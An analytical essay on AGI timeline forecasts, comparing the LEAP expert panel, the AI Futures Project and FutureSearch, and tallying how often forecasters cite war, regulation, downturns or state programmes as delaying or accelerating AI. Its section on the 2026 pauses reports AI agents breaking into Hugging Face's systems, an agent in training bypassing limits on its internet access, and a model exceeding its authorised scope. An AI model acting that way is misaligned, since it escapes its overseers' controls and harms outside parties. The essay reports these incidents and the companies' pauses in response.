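Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drew up their own list of events that might derail AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a much larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), answered a survey question in the spring of 2026 about which factors will enable or block AGI by 2040. LEAP's members have answered surveys about AI roughly once a month since June 2025.

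### Who answers and how they explain themselves

A total of 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, which the institute calls waves. Murphy and colleagues count 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also took part. The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited AI researchers, economists at leading universities and staff at well-known think tanks.

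About 28% of the experts who responded to the invitation had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. The researchers weighted the forecasts to correct for this and found that the headline results hardly changed. But the weighting corrects only the numerical forecasts, so a summary of the written reasons may still lean towards the views of the people who were keenest to take part.

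Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it, or about eight minutes per question. That time often has to cover forecasts for several years and a written rationale. Superforecasters spend about twice as long. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, and it gives prizes for accuracy and for the best rationales. People and language models judge the rationales, using criteria that the institute keeps secret so that nobody can tailor a rationale to them.

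Members of the public wrote nearly two-thirds of the first report's 1.7 million words. The experts wrote 460,000 words, averaging 92 per rationale, or about 5,000 rationales. For each question, the researchers compare people who gave high and low forecasts, describe the reasons that separate them, and include a few quotations. They usually write that "many" or "some" forecasters gave a reason, without giving a number.

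This method explains disagreements well, but it may miss a risk that both sides accept. If optimists and pessimists both mention war as a small danger, war doesn't explain why they disagree, and the researchers have little reason to include it.

### A median of 2050, on a demanding definition

Wave 8 ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. For this question, AGI means a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

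- it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job
- running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Year by which this is 50% likely, if it happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

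The year 2050 is a conditional forecast, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. Experts also gave 2039 as the year by which agreement is 25% likely and 2065 as the year by which it is 75% likely, on the same condition. Multiplying by 80% gives rough unconditional figures:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 75% = 60%

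The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' probabilities for 2050 and 2065. That puts the panel's AGI date at about 2057, so 2050 is about seven years too early. The date is approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year.

A forecaster could assign the missing 20% to a technical dead end, a lasting ban, a catastrophe, or a future in which very capable AI exists but panelists can't agree that it meets the definition. The institute has committed to only about three years of surveys, so anyone forecasting for 2050 has to imagine what a later panel would think.

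The definition is in some ways easier to meet than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, because it doesn't require robots and the system can cost more than the people it replaces. But the system has to beat very good professionals in every desk job, so falling short in a single occupation could delay AGI under this definition. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post sets a higher standard than the main text, requiring "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

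Outside events can also affect this date independently of the pace of research. Suppose a system qualifies at four times the cost of the people it matches, with nearly all of that cost going to computing. If a Taiwan conflict then raised the price of computing by half, the system would cost about six times as much as those people and would no longer qualify, although its abilities hadn't changed.

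A national programme could delay the panel's date for AGI, although forecasters usually expect the opposite. If a government built AGI years early but kept it for its own use, the system wouldn't count because it wouldn't be commercially available. A law against selling very capable models would delay the date in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the institute took up this kind of law in Wave 9, when it asked when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

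Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than experts do, whereas in the institute's 2022 tournament they expected it much later. The definitions and most of the participants differ, so this doesn't show how much any individual's forecast has changed.

### The question about enabling and blocking factors

Asking panelists directly what would enable or block AGI can bring out views they had no time to write down, but giving them a list of factors may also prompt them to choose ones they wouldn't have thought of on their own.

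The Forecasting Research Institute's post lists the question about what would enable or block AGI among its topics, but none of its four findings address that question. The post doesn't give the question's wording, the answer options or the shares of experts, superforecasters and the public who chose each factor. It refers readers to the panel's website for question details and the analysis of rationales. The post therefore doesn't show whether panelists ranked regulation above war or thought either mattered as much as technical limits, and the question can't be included in a count of how often each factor was mentioned.

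The median expert gives AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, so most of the probability is on something delaying it beyond then. A second forecast from the same survey makes the delay look even longer. It uses a measure from METR, a research organisation, which rates the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The median expert thinks that by 2030 AI is more likely than not to succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. Superforecasters expect this by 2028 and the public by 2037.

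That leaves about 20 years between reliable day-long software work and AGI, even if AGI arrives before 2100. A three-year delay from a war or recession would explain only a small part of that gap. Experts probably think most of it comes from the number of occupations, the cost of running the system and abilities that software tasks don't test.

The nearer-term forecasts already look cautious. When the survey opened, the longest task that AI could complete at 80% reliability took a person about 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

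### Technical limits, with percentages

In Wave 2, in the late summer of 2025, the institute asked about seven cognitive limitations of AI. Panelists forecast what percentage of the expert panel would call each one a serious limitation of the best systems at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues give these medians for experts:

| Limitation | Predicted share of the panel in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Judging its own thinking and continuing to learn | 55% |
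| Robotics and dealing with the physical world | 50% |
| Generalising to unfamiliar tasks | 50% |
| Inventing or misstating facts | 35% |
| Shallow reasoning outside mathematics and coding | 30% |
| Working with other AI systems | 30% |
| Long-term memory | 20% |

These figures are forecasts of future opinion, so they don't measure how many experts saw each problem as serious in 2025. They also can't be used to compare technical limits with outside events, because every option was a feature of the AI systems. Still, they are consistent with the long gap before AGI. Robotics hardly matters under the Wave 8 definition, but a system that can't generalise or notice its own mistakes would struggle to outperform good professionals in every office occupation.

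Many forecasters called self-assessment and continual learning the central unsolved problem. They argued that models can't identify gaps in their own knowledge, and one forecaster saw no way to fix this with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Forecasters were much more hopeful about memory. They mostly agreed that developers would solve the memory problem, but disagreed about how soon and how completely.

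Later results have weakened some of the technical doubts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, people with low forecasts commonly said that the fastest progress was over and scores would soon level off. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the problems in the three easier tiers by 2030. Others pointed out that models solved fewer than 10% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, but later models have clearly passed 10%.

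The panel's coding forecasts were too low as well. In Wave 4, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard section of a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That score was five problems out of 15, so luck could have played some part. But the errors in these benchmark forecasts were all underestimates, and none occurred because a forecaster wrongly expected a war or a ban.

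### Reasons for slow and rapid progress

In the first wave, panelists considered three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. The institute wrote detailed scenarios, of which these are the main contrasts:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | About half of eight-hour jobs | Nearly all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Science | Good literature reviews, few solutions to hard problems | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research in weeks or months |
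| Household robots | Basic tasks in consistent surroundings | Basic tasks in any US home | Many tasks, faster and more reliably than most people |
| Experts' average answer | 28% | 49% | 23% |

Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 14%, and the public gave it 26%. (The 49% for the moderate scenario is what remains after the other two.)

People who expected rapid progress mostly extrapolated from existing trends. They wrote that larger models, more data and more computing power had brought steady gains, that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, and that AI might soon improve itself. One used METR's measurements to argue that systems would do weeks or months of work by the late 2020s. Another expected much the same if the trend held, but thought such systems would mostly fit the moderate scenario.

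Forecasters who expected slow progress doubted that language models could get much further without a new kind of technology. They worried about reliability, training data and the price of computing, and one expected energy to be "the chief bottleneck to AI progress". Forecasters agreed most about robots. Even most of those who expected moderate progress accepted that the physical world would be difficult, and a roboticist expected problems with sensors and communication delays however good the AI became.

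The reasons for slow progress in this analysis don't include war, laws, recession or public anger. One panelist wrote that 2025 was the peak of AI hype and that expectations would change, but didn't say that investment would collapse. The only external factor is among the reasons for rapid progress. Some forecasters thought corporate competition and "national security incentives" would drive massive investment, which could remove the shortages of energy and computing.

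This counts as geopolitical racing, since a state that invests in AI for its security is presumably worried about rivals. A stricter reader could object that the summary doesn't mention a rival. Nothing in the summary amounts to national mobilization.

### What the scenario percentages measure

Respondents estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each of the three scenarios in 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. But Murphy and colleagues describe the answers as chances, such as a 23% chance that the world will most closely mirror the rapid scenario. After the report came out, critics on the Effective Altruism Forum raised two objections to how the institute presented the result.

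One objection was that the institute had written as if 23% were the chance of the rapid scenario coming true. Panelists in 2030 will choose the closest description, even if it fits badly. If the world were slightly closer to "rapid" than to "moderate", many panelists would choose "rapid" even if most of what that scenario describes had not happened.

The critics also pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 20% of panelists to disagree and call it rapid. The correct answer to the survey is then 20%, although the expert sees no chance that "rapid" will be the majority's choice. The two measures come closer together if panelists mostly agree with one another. An expert might see a 30% chance of rapid progress and expect 90% of the panel to recognise it, with 5% choosing "rapid" in any other world:

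0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 5% = 27% + 3.5% = 30.5%

According to readers' comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute accepted that its wording needed correcting and revised both the report and the launch post. The 23% remains hard to interpret, because the revision can't show how each panelist had understood the question. The written reasons are less affected, because panelists explained what they expected AI to be able to do.

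The slow scenario also makes it hard to isolate delaying factors. It describes AI that completes half of all eight-hour coding jobs, which some critics thought was already close to AGI and far too ambitious for the lowest option. Panelists would have to choose "slow" even if a depression or a war stopped progress completely in 2026. The 28% therefore combines steady but modest progress with every kind of interruption, and does not show how much each contributed.

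### Electricity, investment and data centres

Forecasters mention outside events more often when the Forecasting Research Institute asks about the resources AI needs. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, up from about 1% in 2024. Superforecasters expected 6% and 10%.

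Many of those with high forecasts cited the enormous sums that technology companies had already committed to data centres. Some also cited rivalry with China, and one saw a chance of an arms race decided mostly by "who can pump the most electricity into AI". Another expected growth both because companies and countries would race each other and because the United States was unlikely to regulate AI's energy use for several years.

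Many of those with low forecasts doubted that the spending could last. They argued that AI companies were losing huge amounts of money on their main business and would have to show results quickly to justify more construction. Others listed physical and political obstacles involving chips, cooling water, transmission lines and permits. Permits count as regulation here, although they apply to any large building and were not introduced to slow AI.

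A lower AI share of US electricity use doesn't always mean slower AI growth. One panelist thought developers would build abroad, where it might be cheaper and politically easier, so AI would keep growing while its share of US electricity fell. More efficient chips could also lower the share, though people with high forecasts expected developers to use any savings to run more AI. Some forecasts were low for reasons unrelated to AI, because electric cars could increase total consumption and reduce AI's share of it.

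The Wave 3 question about investment produced a narrower set of reasons. The median expert expected private investment in AI to reach $260 billion a year by 2030, twice the 2024 figure, with a 25% chance of $175 billion or less and a 25% chance of $400 billion or more. According to Murphy and colleagues, optimists said that many industries had barely begun to use AI and that investment had recovered in 2024 despite high interest rates. Pessimists often feared a bubble. One cited warnings from Deutsche Bank and the consultancy Bain, and another compared the boom to the dot-com bubble of 2000.

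The highlights for this question contain no national programme, which is unsurprising because the investment figures come from a series that covers certain private deals and may leave out government funding and public projects. A panelist who expected the US government to spend hundreds of billions on AI would have had no reason to add that money to the forecast, and might have lowered the forecast if they expected public money to replace private money.

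Panelists did mention state support in answers to other questions, but none of it is large enough to count as national mobilization. One panelist mentioned executive orders that let companies lease federal land for data centres, and another said that the energy department was considering small nuclear reactors next to them. A third, forecasting how many scientific papers would involve AI, cited a $100 million investment by the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic research. This is less than 0.1% of private AI investment in 2024. The same panelist wrote that the government had thrown the agency's research funding into chaos.

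Some panelists also noted that US regulators can approve drugs much faster in an emergency, which might help AI-discovered drugs reach the market sooner. Others expected the usual approval process to take about ten years. The emergency argument comes close to treating a crisis as an accelerating factor, but a pandemic that shortens drug approval doesn't necessarily bring more money into AI, and nobody quoted on this question said it would. Panelists discussed regulation at length when the outcome they were forecasting required a regulator's approval.

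In Wave 4, at the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the world's largest data centres. The median expert expected their total capacity to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts in 2030, which is within the range the International Energy Agency projected. Panelists again disagreed about whether the construction was a bubble or whether AI agents would earn enough to pay for it. The institute's summary of this wave contains no reasons about conflict, export controls or state spending.

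Such reasons would fit better in the panel's separate wave on security and geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's May 2026 post mentions that wave but doesn't report its rationales, so the count can't include them.

### Counting the panel's outside factors

Murphy and colleagues also report a first-wave question that asked panelists to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 on a scale of earlier technologies, where 8 means as important as electricity. Forecasters who gave low ratings expected shortages of energy, chips and production capacity to slow AI's effects, and one mentioned regulation. Some also thought the highest levels would require changes in politics and culture. The question was repeated in Wave 8. Among people who answered both times, experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

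The table treats the panel as one group, so it counts each factor at most once per question. It draws on the published summaries and highlights because the researchers don't report how often panelists mentioned each factor.

| Factor | Progress scenarios | Effect on society | Electricity | Investment | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulation or deliberate slowdown | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
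| Economic downturn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Public backlash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All delaying factors** | **0** | **1** | **2** | **1** | **1** |
| National mobilization | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crisis-driven investment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Geopolitical racing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **All accelerating factors** | **1** | **0** | **1** | **0** | **0** |
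| Commercial competition (separate) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Delaying factors are mentioned five times and accelerating factors twice. Excluding permits would make the count four to two, and excluding "national security incentives" instead would make it five to one. The balance therefore depends on one or two judgements about short phrases. None of these questions asked for the date of AGI. The progress scenarios come closest, and the only external factor mentioned there is an accelerating one.

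On electricity, the researchers write that "many" low forecasters raised doubts about the AI business, while only "some" high forecasters mentioned competition between countries. Fear of a bubble was therefore probably the more common reason, but the summary doesn't give the number of people in each group.

Policy specialists are the largest group of experts on the panel, and they might write more than others about laws and rival states. This is hard to check because the summaries generally don't identify which kind of expert gave a reason. But policy specialists' forecasts look much like the other experts'. When Murphy and colleagues compared the four kinds of expert in pairs, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not far above what chance would produce.

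All three mentions of a downturn concern an AI bubble. The panel's pessimists mostly expected investors to leave because AI wouldn't earn enough to justify its cost. That is partly a forecast about the technology itself, so this cause of delay becomes much less likely if AI agents turn out to be as useful as the optimists expect. A financial crisis that began in the housing market, by contrast, could cut AI spending even if the technology was improving quickly.

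## The AI Futures Project's forecasts with and without outside interruptions

LEAP's published summaries rarely show how far any one reason moved a forecast. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, makes this easier to see by publishing its models' output alongside the changes its forecasters make afterwards. The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years while the United States and China race each other. Its forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's founders.

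### The milestones and the two kinds of forecast

The project mostly avoids dating "AGI" because people define the term so differently. It forecasts narrower milestones instead:

- A **superhuman coder** can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, but 30 times faster. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers.
- An **automated coder** is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
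- A **top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project treats this as its version of AGI.

A model's output is the date from running the calculation many times with a forecaster's guesses for each input. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes this from an "all-things-considered" forecast, which is the forecaster's overall judgment of what will happen. Forecasters who expect a war or a ban that the model leaves out can allow for it in their overall judgment.

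### The 2025 forecast and FutureSearch's later date

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used two models to forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive. One extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. The other estimates when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds time for difficulties those tasks leave out, such as very large codebases. Forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates with the second model.

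| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-length model | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| RE-Bench model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgment | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The forecast assumes no large catastrophe (such as a solar flare, a pandemic or a nuclear war), no slowdown imposed by governments or companies, and no significant disruption to supply chains. It doesn't exclude any event that would speed up AI. Lifland and Jurkovic write that the overall judgments also account for influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics, but they give no figure for either. Lifland later gave different reasons for his own later date. He thought the model might be mistaken or missing something, and other forecasting methods pointed to later dates.

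The RE-Bench model includes one economic constraint. From 2029, it halves the growth in computing because companies may struggle to keep increasing their investment, even without a recession or crash. A government could make the most difference at this point by paying for growth that private investors no longer would, but the model has no input for such a programme.

FutureSearch was more explicit about outside events. Schwarz, in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, reports that its median moved from January 2032 in the model to November 2033 overall. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* gives three main reasons for adding what it calls about one year, although those two dates are 22 months apart:

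- Governments may intervene more, or there may be a geopolitical crisis such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.
- Leading companies may stumble. OpenAI, for example, might lose a lawsuit over its plan to restructure.
- Companies may not make superhuman coders their top priority.

Schwarz doesn't divide the delay among these reasons. If they contributed equally, governments and Taiwan together would account for four to seven months. The technical disagreements were larger, adding up to 39 months at the 2024 pace of progress. Compared with the AI Futures forecasters, FutureSearch expected AI to need 14 more months to learn to work without ready-made feedback, eight more to handle large codebases, seven more to become cheap and fast enough, and ten more for unforeseen difficulties.

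Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, write that government intervention "might turn out to be the single most important consideration". They point to US tariffs on foreign chip suppliers, announced the day before AI 2027 came out. They also think intervention is more likely if progress is slower, because governments have more time to act. A forecaster who expects a superhuman coder in 2032 for technical reasons therefore has more reason to add a delay for intervention than one who expects it in 2027.

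In May 2025, Lifland corrected how the models treat diminishing returns, the tendency for each improvement in software to take more research than the last. The correction pushed the median of the task-length model back by 13 months, slightly more than the "about one year" of delay that FutureSearch attributed to governments, Taiwan and company problems combined.

### Model errors and faster progress

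*AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the project's earlier models in December 2025 and introduced the automated coder. With Lifland's inputs, it gave a median of late 2030. He moved this to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model, as before, and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range around it, giving a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. His explanation covered whether AI can keep learning after training, how to interpret METR's measurements of task length, how fast companies' revenue was growing, and private information that pointed to earlier dates. None of these reasons involves a war, a law or a government programme.

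Lifland made one large adjustment towards an earlier date. As of January 2026, he expected top-expert-dominating AI about 18 months earlier than the model predicted, because the model leaves out AI's automation of chip research and much of the wider economy. This automation would be a consequence of advanced AI, so it doesn't count as an external factor.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), they made the change because task lengths were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half and because coding agents had impressed them in real use.

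FutureSearch moved its own date from 2032 to 2031, even though the government had become much more involved. The US defence department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of its terms, the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and a judge had blocked the designation. FutureSearch had predicted this kind of friction, but now doubted that it would slow development much. It also noted that little had been heard from China, and took this as evidence against China having a major role. This is a rare case of a forecasting team reconsidering an outside factor after seeing it happen. Its doubt that the friction would matter much makes sense, because a contract dispute takes away one customer but leaves the company's chips and researchers in place.

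### As fast as technically feasible

The August 2026 update appears to be the project's most recent as of early October. It relies mainly on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. In a simplified version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate until AI reaches the level of an automated coder:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

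Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in the first half of 2028. An outside event would mostly affect the doubling time. If a chip shortage or a limit on computing stretched it to ten months, the wait would be 42 months and the automated coder would arrive in early 2030.

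The forecasters' adjustments in August again concerned the technology and the model. Lifland cited unknown mistakes and training data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to account for unknown factors. He also expected companies to invest more than he had expected in December, which was a reason for a higher chance.

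The update also changed the forecasts to assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government intervention to slow it. The forecasters say they had been unclear about this before. Their supporting documents implied that they were adjusting for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice they hadn't thought much about such slowdowns, and some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none.

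Given this admission, the project's earlier "all-things-considered" dates may have included little or none of the risk of a war or a pause, though a reader in January 2026 would reasonably have assumed they included it. If so, the dates were somewhat earlier than the forecasters' full beliefs supported, unless the forecasters had also left out some accelerating factors.

The new condition clearly excludes deliberate slowdowns. It is less clear whether it also excludes a state-led push, which could make a large difference to the forecast. In the earlier example, AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by some year in normal conditions and a 70% chance with a national programme, and a war and a programme each have a 20% chance of happening.

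| What "as fast as technically feasible" could mean | Calculation | Chance of AGI by that year |
|---|---|---|
| No war and no national programme | – | 40% |
| No war, and a programme as likely as it really is | 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 70% | 47.5% |
| No war, and a programme certain to happen | – | 70% |

The numbers are closest to the 40% case, since they are based on nobody slowing AI down and companies continuing to pay for it, with no separate allowance for a government that speeds it up. Taken literally, the phrase suggests the 70% case, because a government that spent as much as it could would make development faster. But the forecasters' only stated example is the absence of a slowdown, and their inputs don't describe an all-out effort. Halstead expects investment to grow by a certain amount, which would make no sense if the model were based on the most that anyone could spend.

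The project mentions war, deliberate slowdown and other catastrophe in its 2025 conditions, and deliberate slowdown again in its August forecast for the automated coder. FutureSearch mentions war and regulation. Under the counting rule, that makes six delaying mentions and no accelerating ones. "Geopolitics", "macroeconomics" and "supply chain disruptions" are too vague to count.

### Whether the race sets the date in AI 2027

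In the AI 2027 story, China brings its AI companies together in a national effort in 2026 and steals a leading American model in early 2027. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the US government "wakes up" at about the same time. A reader could easily assume this rivalry is why AI arrives so soon.

Neither timeline model has an input for Chinese spending, American fear of China or a government programme, yet both gave 2027 as one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder. The team used the models mostly as a sanity check, not to set the story's date of March 2027, but under both models that date is plausible without a race. The money in the story comes mainly from customers. According to Schwarz and colleagues, the AI Futures forecasters supposed that the leading company might reach $100 billion in revenue by mid-2027 and use it to pay for its computing.

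Rivalry matters mostly after the superhuman coder arrives. The AI 2027 team runs role-playing exercises based on the story, which begin in April 2027, just after a company has built the superhuman coder. Players decide whether to race, negotiate or slow down, and in some games Taiwan is invaded. These choices come too late to affect the coder's arrival, but they could affect when AI surpasses human experts at everything else.

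Racing may still matter indirectly, as it did in Sentinel's forecasts of a pause, because it makes a slowdown less likely, and Lifland and Jurkovic assume there won't be one.

Schwarz and colleagues claim that the AI 2027 team left out earlier government intervention for the sake of the narrative. In the interview AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland says instead that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the main points, including government involvement, and invented only the details. The AI 2027 website supports his account, since it describes major intervention as unlikely before anyone builds an automated research engineer. The omission therefore looks like a forecast that FutureSearch disagreed with, rather than just a plot convenience.

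Events since then suggest that the national race wasn't needed for fast progress. In August 2026, the project estimated that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, depending on the measures used. But the forecasters saw no sign that China had consolidated its AI companies or made an exceptional effort to acquire chips, which was one of the story's main political events.

### What the pauses of 2026 do to the forecast

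In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

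OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company promised to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

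Some executives wanted the whole industry to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI (September 2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive agreed. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, reports that President Trump disagreed and promised never to "stifle" AI. The slowdown was therefore company policy and not required by law.

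The August forecast excludes these decisions by assumption, so it can't be used to estimate how much they will delay AI, but it can serve as a baseline for measuring the delay. A two-week pause is very short compared with a 21-month wait. An open-ended pause could matter much more, but the delay may still be shorter than the pause. The automated coder arrives when the leading company has one, so if OpenAI stops and a rival three months behind continues, the date moves by about three months.

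The forecast will also be harder to check. If an automated coder arrives in 2029 instead of early 2028, the forecasters could attribute the delay to the pauses, while critics could say the model was too optimistic. Settling this would require estimating how fast AI would have advanced without the pauses, which is itself difficult.

It can also be hard to tell a technical obstacle from a chosen slowdown. OpenAI chose to pause because it couldn't reliably control its agents. Halstead had already suggested that alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, might hold up the automated coder. A company can't lay off its engineers if the AI that replaces them keeps exceeding its authority. On that view, a forecast of what is technically feasible should include some of the time OpenAI spends on better controls.

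The AI Futures Project extends trends in coding uplift, revenue and task length. If companies train less in late 2026, those trends may flatten, and future updates that extend them will include the slowdown in a forecast that is supposed to exclude it. The forecasters would have to correct the data first, or state which pauses the new baseline already includes.

Anyone who wants an unconditional forecast has to add the risk of a slowdown separately. Suppose a reader accepts Halstead's 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to halve it:

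0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30% = 45% + 7.5% = 52.5%

The same reader should also consider whether a government might speed up development, since Halstead's 60% probably makes little allowance for that. The August version of the model now simulates the leading company's training runs and can estimate the effect of policies that limit computing. The reader still has to estimate the probability that anyone will adopt such a policy.

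## How often each factor appears across the groups

Neither the AI Futures Project nor FutureSearch gave an outside event as a reason for an earlier date, and the other groups mostly didn't either. The table below shows the mentions from all the groups, with separate columns for the XPT's questions about dates and about costs.

"Named" means at least one team or group gave the factor as a reason. "Number" means someone also attached a probability or a size to it. "Both ways" refers to the one sentence in which a team thought war might either slow AI or speed it up. "Not found" means only that the factor wasn't found in the published text. The figures in brackets are the number of mentions.

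| Factor | XPT: dates | XPT: costs and spending | Samotsvety | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | LEAP | AI Futures and FutureSearch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | Both ways (1) | Named (2) | Number (1) | Number (1) | Not found | Named (2) | 7 |
| Regulation or deliberate slowdown | Named (1) | Named (1) | Not found | Number (1) | Named (2) | Named (3) | 8 |
| Economic downturn | Not found | Named (2) | Not found | Number (1) | Named (3) | Not found | 6 |
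| Public backlash | Not found | Named (1) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | 1 |
| Other catastrophe | Number (4) | Number (2) | Number (1) | Number (1) | Not found | Named (1) | 9 |
| **All delaying factors** | **6** | **8** | **2** | **4** | **5** | **6** | **31** |
| National mobilization | Not found | Named (1) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | 1 |
| Crisis-driven investment | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | 0 |
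| Geopolitical racing | Both ways (1) | Named (1) | Not found | Not found | Named (2) | Not found | 4 |
| **All accelerating factors** | **1** | **2** | **0** | **0** | **2** | **0** | **5** |

The groups gave numbers only for delaying factors, in eight cells of the table. Four are from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, and one is Samotsvety's adjustment for Taiwan. The other three are small chances of catastrophe, which XPT teams and two Samotsvety members used to explain the far end of their ranges. FutureSearch added about a year for governments, Taiwan and company troubles together, so it gave no separate figure for any of them.

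The delays forecasters name are mostly wars, laws, crashes and disasters. Public backlash appears only once, the same as national mobilization, so forecasters don't list every delay they can think of. The LEAP column is the only one that doesn't include war, possibly because the panel covered security and geopolitics in a separate survey.

### How much rests on single sentences

The five accelerating mentions come from four short passages. Team 337 supplied two, a national project and a race with China, in three consecutive sentences about spending. Team 339 supplied one in parentheses. The other two come from brief remarks by LEAP panelists about "national security incentives" and about countries competing to power their data centres. Without team 337's passage, the tally would be 31 to three, and no group would have named a national project.

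The delaying mentions come from more places, but some of them are weak. Nine concern catastrophes, which barely move a median date. Another three are events that the AI Futures Project assumed would not happen, so they didn't delay its forecasts. One is about building permits. Dropping all 13 leaves 18 delaying mentions and five accelerating ones. Counting ordinary commercial competition as an accelerating factor would raise the accelerating total to eight, which is still less than half the delaying total.

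Splitting delay into five factors and acceleration into three also favours delay, because mentions of delay can be counted in more rows. A cruder comparison, which avoids this problem and doesn't depend on how many teams a tournament had, is to count the columns that contain at least one factor of each kind. All six contain a delaying factor and three contain an accelerating factor, so delay leads by only two to one.

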